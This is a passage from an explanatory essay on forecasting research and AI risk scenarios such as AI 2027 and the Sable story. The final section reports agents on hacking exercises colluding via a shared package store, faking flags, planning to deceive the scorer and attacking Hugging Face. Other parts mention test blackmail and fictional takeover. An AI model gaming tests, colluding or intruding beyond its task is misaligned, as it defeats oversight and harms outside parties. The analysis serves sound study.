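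When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the proportions that the scenarios had suggested. Caplan says the exercises made people less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. LeCompte calls the evidence for this limited, and it does seem thin, since the exercises covered only two subjects and Canada's staying together is a single outcome. Quebec voted against sovereignty in 1995 by about one percentage point, so a small change in the vote could have made the higher estimates look more accurate. The totals above 100 per cent are a firmer result, because they would be wrong whatever happened to Canada.

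### Reasons to be less sure

Evidence also shows that imagining alternatives helps, though mostly for people who were too confident to begin with. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite research in which people were wrong about 20 per cent of the time on answers they had called absolutely certain, even though they were willing to bet money on them. In their own experiments, people answered general knowledge questions and said how sure they were. Those who first wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong gave more realistic levels of confidence. Writing down a reason why it might be right made no real difference, perhaps because people think of those reasons anyway.

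Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar instruction in 1984 on supporters and opponents of the death penalty who read research about whether it deters murder. Each side normally finds fault with the study whose result it dislikes. Asking people to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce this bias. It helped more to ask them whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite.

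Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, applied the idea to the kind of business planning that the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made famous. Each scenario is a single consistent story, and the differences between the stories represent the planners' uncertainty. A manager asked for a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing next year's oil price usually gives one that is too narrow. Schoemaker found that people gave wider ranges after working through several contrasting scenarios.

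Widening people's ranges usually improves their forecasts if the ranges were too narrow to begin with. But a wider range isn't always better. A manager could always be right by saying that oil will cost between nothing and a million dollars, but that forecast would be useless.

Schoemaker's result and Tetlock's may well have the same cause. In both cases, people imagined unusual futures and then took them more seriously. This helps a manager who had barely considered that the oil price could halve, but harms an expert who had already given the break-up of Canada about the right probability. So we can't tell whether a scenario exercise will help someone without knowing which way their initial forecast was wrong, and when the subject is new, nobody may know that.

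### A tournament with scores

The best test of scenarios in forecasting comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues describe entering a team of volunteers who estimated the chances of real events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by the end of the year. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Some people worked alone, some could see others' answers, and some worked in teams.

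The researchers measured accuracy with the **Brier score**, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 90 per cent chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A forecast of 50 per cent on a question with two outcomes scores 0.5.

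These are the average scores for forecasts made in the first week of a question, among questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training forecast better than those with none, and people with probability training did better still. Both differences were statistically significant. But scenario training seems to have helped mainly early in a question. In the middle two weeks, people working alone scored 0.40 with or without it, and teams scored 0.33 either way. These averages are only a rough guide because people chose their own questions, but the pattern makes sense, since thinking of possible futures is most useful before much news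 has come in.

But the trainees were not writing stories. Their course taught them to consider more possibilities and draw decision trees, but also to avoid predicting too much change and to make sure that the probabilities of competing outcomes didn't add up to more than 100 per cent. Tetlock's experts on Canada had made both mistakes. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from imagining futures rather than from the warnings against these mistakes.

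Probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, and to average estimates from different sources. Mellers and colleagues kept it for the second year and dropped scenario training. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes how Chang and colleagues later analysed four years of the project. He calls the project's training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. The improvement was modest. In an Edge (2015) class, Tetlock put the improvement at about 10 per cent for an hour of training, and said that practice probably matters more in the long run.

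### One story or several

The best-supported finding is that imagining a single outcome makes it seem more likely. Koehler's review covers many experiments, and the effect appeared for elections as well as personal misfortunes. It is less certain that this makes forecasts worse, because most of the experiments compared the estimates of different groups with each other rather than with what happened.

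Vividness may matter less than it seems. The clause about Poland supplied a cause without being at all vivid. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58 per cent wrongly chose the second. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 per cent made the same mistake. A dry report that links its events convincingly could therefore mislead a forecaster as much as a gripping novel.

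Tetlock's experts imagined several futures, and that did not prevent the problem. It seems to matter more that one of the futures contradicts what the forecaster expects. Koriat and colleagues found good evidence for this, though they used quiz questions rather than predictions.

One reason to write down probabilities afterwards is that people can't notice that their estimates add up to 158 per cent if they never state them. There is also a little direct evidence that it helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller, compared with the 85 per cent who had called it more probable. The tournament doesn't test whether scoring the forecasts helps, because everyone in it received scores.

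In 2020 Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic proposed combining the two methods. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes the idea as scenario planning for several possible futures, together with forecasts that assign numerical probabilities to events. Planners would use the scenarios to choose questions, and forecasters would estimate the answers. The proposal uses stories to find possibilities, which they do fairly well, but it did not report a trial of the combined method.

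A reader could try something similar with a novel about rebellious machines. Before reading it, she could write down how likely she thinks such a rebellion is. Afterwards, she could imagine a future in which the machines cause no trouble, then check that her new probabilities add up to 100 per cent. It is uncertain how much this would help, because none of these experiments used a whole novel. But if her estimate went up, she could still ask which fact about real machines had changed her mind.

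## What did AI 2027 and similar scenarios add to the case about AI risk?

Novelists rarely say how likely their plots are, but some recent stories about AI come with forecasts. The best known is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It is a **scenario**, a dated and detailed account of one way the future might go. Most of it runs month by month from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, led the project, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote much of the prose.

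AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking roughly fifty times as fast as a person. OpenBrain isn't sure that Agent-4 shares its aims, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story has two endings. In the "Race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and by 2035 humanity is gone and laboratories and data centres cover the Earth. The machines keep some bioengineered, human-like creatures, which sit in offices and approve of everything. In the "Slowdown" ending, people survive, but a few of them hold power that nobody can take away.

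Five research supplements to *AI 2027* explain its reasoning about computing power, dates, the speed of later progress, the goals AI systems might develop, and security. Nearly a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions have now read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. The AI Futures Project notes that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

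People took the scenario seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he wrote a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", that described the next five years of AI year by year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander praises his "eerie accuracy" between 2021 and 2025. Alexander worked on AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge. Selection is also a problem, as with Cartmill's story about the uranium bomb, because many people made predictions about AI in 2021 and we hear most about the ones who did well. Still, five years of specific predictions are harder to get right by luck than one.

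### Four chances in a hundred billion

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction, not science. He thought it used narrative technique where it should have used forecasting. For example, Agent-2 improves by training on data that other copies of Agent-2 produce. This real method works well in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody knows how to check invented data about a drone war between India and Pakistan, and the story doesn't say how OpenBrain solves this problem. When Agent-3 arrives, readers learn about it partly from a briefing for the President, so the story has moved on to politics before they can ask how anyone built it.

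Marcus is right that a worried President gives us no reason to think Agent-3 is possible. But the supplements do contain arguments, and he calls the one about programming thoughtful. He objects that it shows only that superhuman programming could arrive by 2027, whereas the ending requires much more.

Marcus then estimated the probability of the ending. He supposed that it requires eight unlikely events, each independent of the others and with a 5 per cent chance. The chance that all eight happen is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

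Marcus assumed "for simplicity" that the steps were independent, but each step makes some of the others easier. If AI systems became very good at AI research, they would have a better chance of solving the technical problems that come next. Suppose we keep 5 per cent for the first step and give each of the other seven an even chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 1 in 2,600, which is ten million times his figure. If the later steps have an 80 per cent chance each, it is about 1 per cent. These numbers are as arbitrary as his, so the calculation can settle little. Some steps may still be close to independent. A machine that is good at research might have no wish to harm anyone, and Marcus mentions that the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it very unlikely that machines would ever choose to enslave us.

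Marcus's figure is also the chance of one exact path. Someone can worry about AI without believing in the office creatures or expecting car factories to switch quickly to making robots. The chance of disaster, like the chance of nuclear war, depends on all the ways it could happen. Marcus also says that if one unlikely step happens late, the whole timeline moves back. That is a good reason to doubt the dates, but when he multiplies the probabilities, he counts a step that happens three years late as one that never happens.

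### Forty-five months to infinity

The date in the title depends on when AI systems become "superhuman coders", able to do an AI researcher's programming about thirty times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One of the forecasters' methods used the **time horizon**, the length of task an AI system can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate and assumed that it would double in the next four and a half months. They gave roughly equal weight to two curves, one where every later doubling takes the same time, before allowing for AI's help with research, and one where each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

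The second curve has an odd property. The times taken by all its doublings add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

That sum contains infinitely many doublings, so the horizon passes any given length within 45 months, even if the machines could do only a nanosecond's work at the start. When someone reran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, its most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

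A curve like this could still be a reasonable approximation over a year or two. Successive doublings might get easier, since a programmer who can handle a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one. But the forecasters gave little evidence for the 10 per cent figure, on which the date heavily depends, and they have since rebuilt the model. According to the AI Futures Project, the original model gave Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, a date of December 2028. He put his own median at 2030 to allow for things the model had missed, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

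Readers could also misunderstand what the date meant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives its writer's opinion rather than the institute's, says that nobody involved seemed to expect events to go as fast as they do in the story. The year 2027 was closer to the mode, the single most likely date, than to the median, the date by which the events have an even chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent, and 2029 and 2030 10 per cent each, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030, and she gives an 80 per cent chance that the events won't happen in 2027.

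The same essay calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Its writers asked at each point what would most plausibly happen next, and wars, terrorist attacks and sudden tariffs are almost never the most plausible next event. But over several years, at least one such event will probably happen, and it is more likely to delay AI than to speed it up. For much the same reason, people who plan a building project step by step underestimate how long it will take.

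Adding a war wouldn't solve the problem, because by the conjunction rule any particular war makes the story less likely, even if the story then looks more like real history. But readers can correct for smoothness fairly easily by expecting everything to take longer. The essay also takes the danger seriously. It describes "Race" as the only realistic ending and says "Slowdown" depends on wildly optimistic miracles.

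### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared a few months after AI 2027. One of its three parts is a story about Sable, an AI system that escapes its makers' control and eventually wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration of how this could happen rather than a prediction. They argue that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the route to it. For example, a beginner playing chess against the best program can be sure he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him.

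The chess comparison helps answer whether a much more intelligent machine could beat us if it tried. But a chess program always tries to win, and we don't know whether a superhuman machine would try to defeat us. We can't learn this from the story, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose what Sable wants.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) mainly criticizes this gap. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They complain that nearly every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story or opens with one, and that these stories replace testable premises. Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods will produce machines with alien preferences. According to Barnett and colleagues, the chapter that should establish this has an 800-word dialogue between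 two aliens and a longer story about an invented AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems.

In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cite real cases, including a Claude model's attempts at blackmail, and say they look just like what the theory of alien drives predicts. But they also say that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. That seems right for what a chatbot says about itself. But if bad behaviour in tests counts in favour of the theory, good behaviour in the same tests has to count against it, or the theory isn't predicting the results. Suppose a test has a 60 per cent chance of turning up blackmail if the theory is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. Finding blackmail then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which supports the theory, and finding none has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57,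 which counts against it.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that because blackmail and cheating are human behaviours, the cases support "human drives" instead. Perhaps they do, but this isn't very reassuring. As one person commented on their essay, a human who became superintelligent might be dangerous too, simply by wanting things the rest of us don't.

The charge that Sable's story is unfalsifiable is partly unfair, because a story meant only to illustrate a possibility doesn't need to make predictions. But that also means no event in the next few years could show the story was wrong, whereas AI 2027 gave dates and figures that people could check.

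### Writing a plan down as a story

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, thinks the scenario's detail has another use. Its 2025 *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better. The group thinks many proposals would fail this test.

One example is the plan to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. Retraining has helped in the past because machines that took over some jobs created others. But if AI systems can do all office work, some of the people they replace might move to manual jobs. The scenario's writer then has to say how many such jobs there are and how long AI researchers will take to build robots that can do them too. The slogan "beat China" has a similar problem. The essay quotes the writer Gwern asking what America would do with a one-year lead, apart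 from starting a cyberwar, bargaining, or enjoying the economic growth until China caught up.

The best example comes from their own work. While drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder, they realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking that both sides were keeping to it, and that much of this technology did not exist. So, earlier in the story, they added a crash programme to develop it, and they also gave it a higher priority in their real recommendations.

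The writers learned that if a pause is to start by a certain date, someone must have built the means of verifying it by then. This doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous or whether the two countries would ever sign. Norton would probably say that a dated list of requirements would have revealed the gap just as well, and the characters do seem to have contributed nothing. But people who argue for a pause in general terms don't usually write such a list, and these writers had to because their story had dates.

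They also concede several drawbacks. Like a novel, a scenario doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of. Busy officials would rather read a list of principles. Writing a scenario can make people more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. The writers think the biggest risk is relying too much on one future, and they cite the simulation heuristic as a reason a future they have described in detail may seem too likely. They recommend checking each policy against other futures and writing several scenarios.

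The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control the best systems. In "The Plateau", models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors because developers have run short of training data. That prediction now looks wrong, but a government that had prepared for all five scenarios would not have depended on it.

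The scenario with the pause came out in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the two governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Even this detailed story has gaps. One reader pointed out that it considers many political outcomes but omits one in which the American government takes over the AI companies, which voters who dislike those companies might well support. The writers had advised checking whether everyone in a story is following their incentives, and this reader thought they had overlooked politicians' incentives.

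### Marking AI 2027

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). These are some of the results:

| Subject | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
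| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They used the numerical predictions to compare the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. If the scenario puts an event 12 months after publication and it happens after 16, progress is at 75 per cent of the predicted pace. Overall, they put the pace for 2025 at about 65 per cent.

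The average combines very different results. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but the score on the programming test, which started at 72 per cent, rose only about a fifth as far as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories because seven of the fifteen individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent. For time horizons, progress almost exactly matched a typical run of their 2025 model, but it was only two-thirds as fast as the line on their originally published graph, which contained an error. The match doesn't show that the strange curve is right, because many different curves look alike for the first year.

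In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again. It estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and used 75 as its working figure. The group had dropped some of the older predictions, including the one about the programming test, so this doesn't mean that progress had sped up since February. It also counted a clear miss, because the scenario had China merging its AI companies' work into one national effort in mid-2026, and as far as the group could tell this had not happened. The public seemed to care less about AI than the group had predicted, at least according to the survey it had chosen as a measure.

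The group graded its own predictions, and it admits that some of the qualitative ones it marked correct were easy. For example, the scenario's description of how companies train a chatbot to follow written rules was already true when it was published. But few people who write about the future publish figures that could prove them wrong, and fewer go back to check them. The grades are good evidence that these forecasters understood the AI business and AI's progress in programming better than someone who expected little to change.

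"Race" and "Slowdown", the two endings of AI 2027, share the same story until the autumn of 2027, so the predictions checked so far are not evidence about a takeover. Even if reality had matched the scenario perfectly up to August 2026, that would not favour the ending in which everyone dies over the one in which people survive. Accurate predictions of OpenBrain's revenue also don't support the claim about extinction, which depends on what goals machines will have and whether people can control them.

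### A doubt with a deadline

AI 2027 said that by late 2025 OpenBrain would have a system that was great at helping with AI research. Marcus seriously doubted it. He thought such systems would probably remain demonstrations, with engineers still fixing bugs, "for years".

He was mostly right about 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by the end of that year AI systems had helped a good deal with programming, but less with other parts of research. In a controlled trial, experienced programmers even took longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025.

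He was wrong about the years that would follow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. So help from AI, which Marcus did not expect for years, seems to have become important within about a year of his deadline.

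The estimate is rough. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and says the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models.

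AI 2027 has AI systems making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figure is very similar, but METR measured how quickly models improve, which also depends on computing power and staff. The range around METR's figure, 1.1 to 2.9, would have fitted a much more cautious scenario almost as well.

Faster research is a step towards OpenBrain's situation, but we can't infer from it whether the resulting systems are dangerous. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

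### Seven hundred agents

In the same month, some AI agents did something that could have come from a scenario. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. An agent passes an exercise by breaking into a program and retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, and some exercises were accidentally impossible to solve.

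Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. One agent organised much of the work and gave others hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own exercises by taking part in experiments so that the rest could learn from the results. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that this was outside their task.

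The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to generate the flags without solving the exercises. But they acted on the assumption that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not earned, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They broke into another company's systems to get around this check, which, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built.

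If a novelist had invented all this, readers would not have learned whether or how often such things happen. The incident refutes the view that agents would never cooperate against their instructions unless someone told them to. It also makes it much less speculative that AI systems could get into computers outside the company, a step that many stories rely on. The agents were trying to pass a test rather than rebel or survive, a motive that hardly any story uses.

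Real events also provide numbers, but it matters which ones we use. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents on the message board, but only a few per cent of those OpenAI had launched. Neither figure measures the chance that an agent will attack given the opportunity, because many of the others never found the board, and those that did were often already looking for a way to cheat.

The investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. The step from agents that cheat on a test to the machines in "Race" would also be large, since nothing in the transcripts shows what these agents would do with power over a country.

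But the investigators could discover their mistakes about the incident. At first they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, with a fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name. Readers of AI 2027 can't check its account against more transcripts from OpenBrain, because Agent-4 is fictional and did only what the scenario describes.
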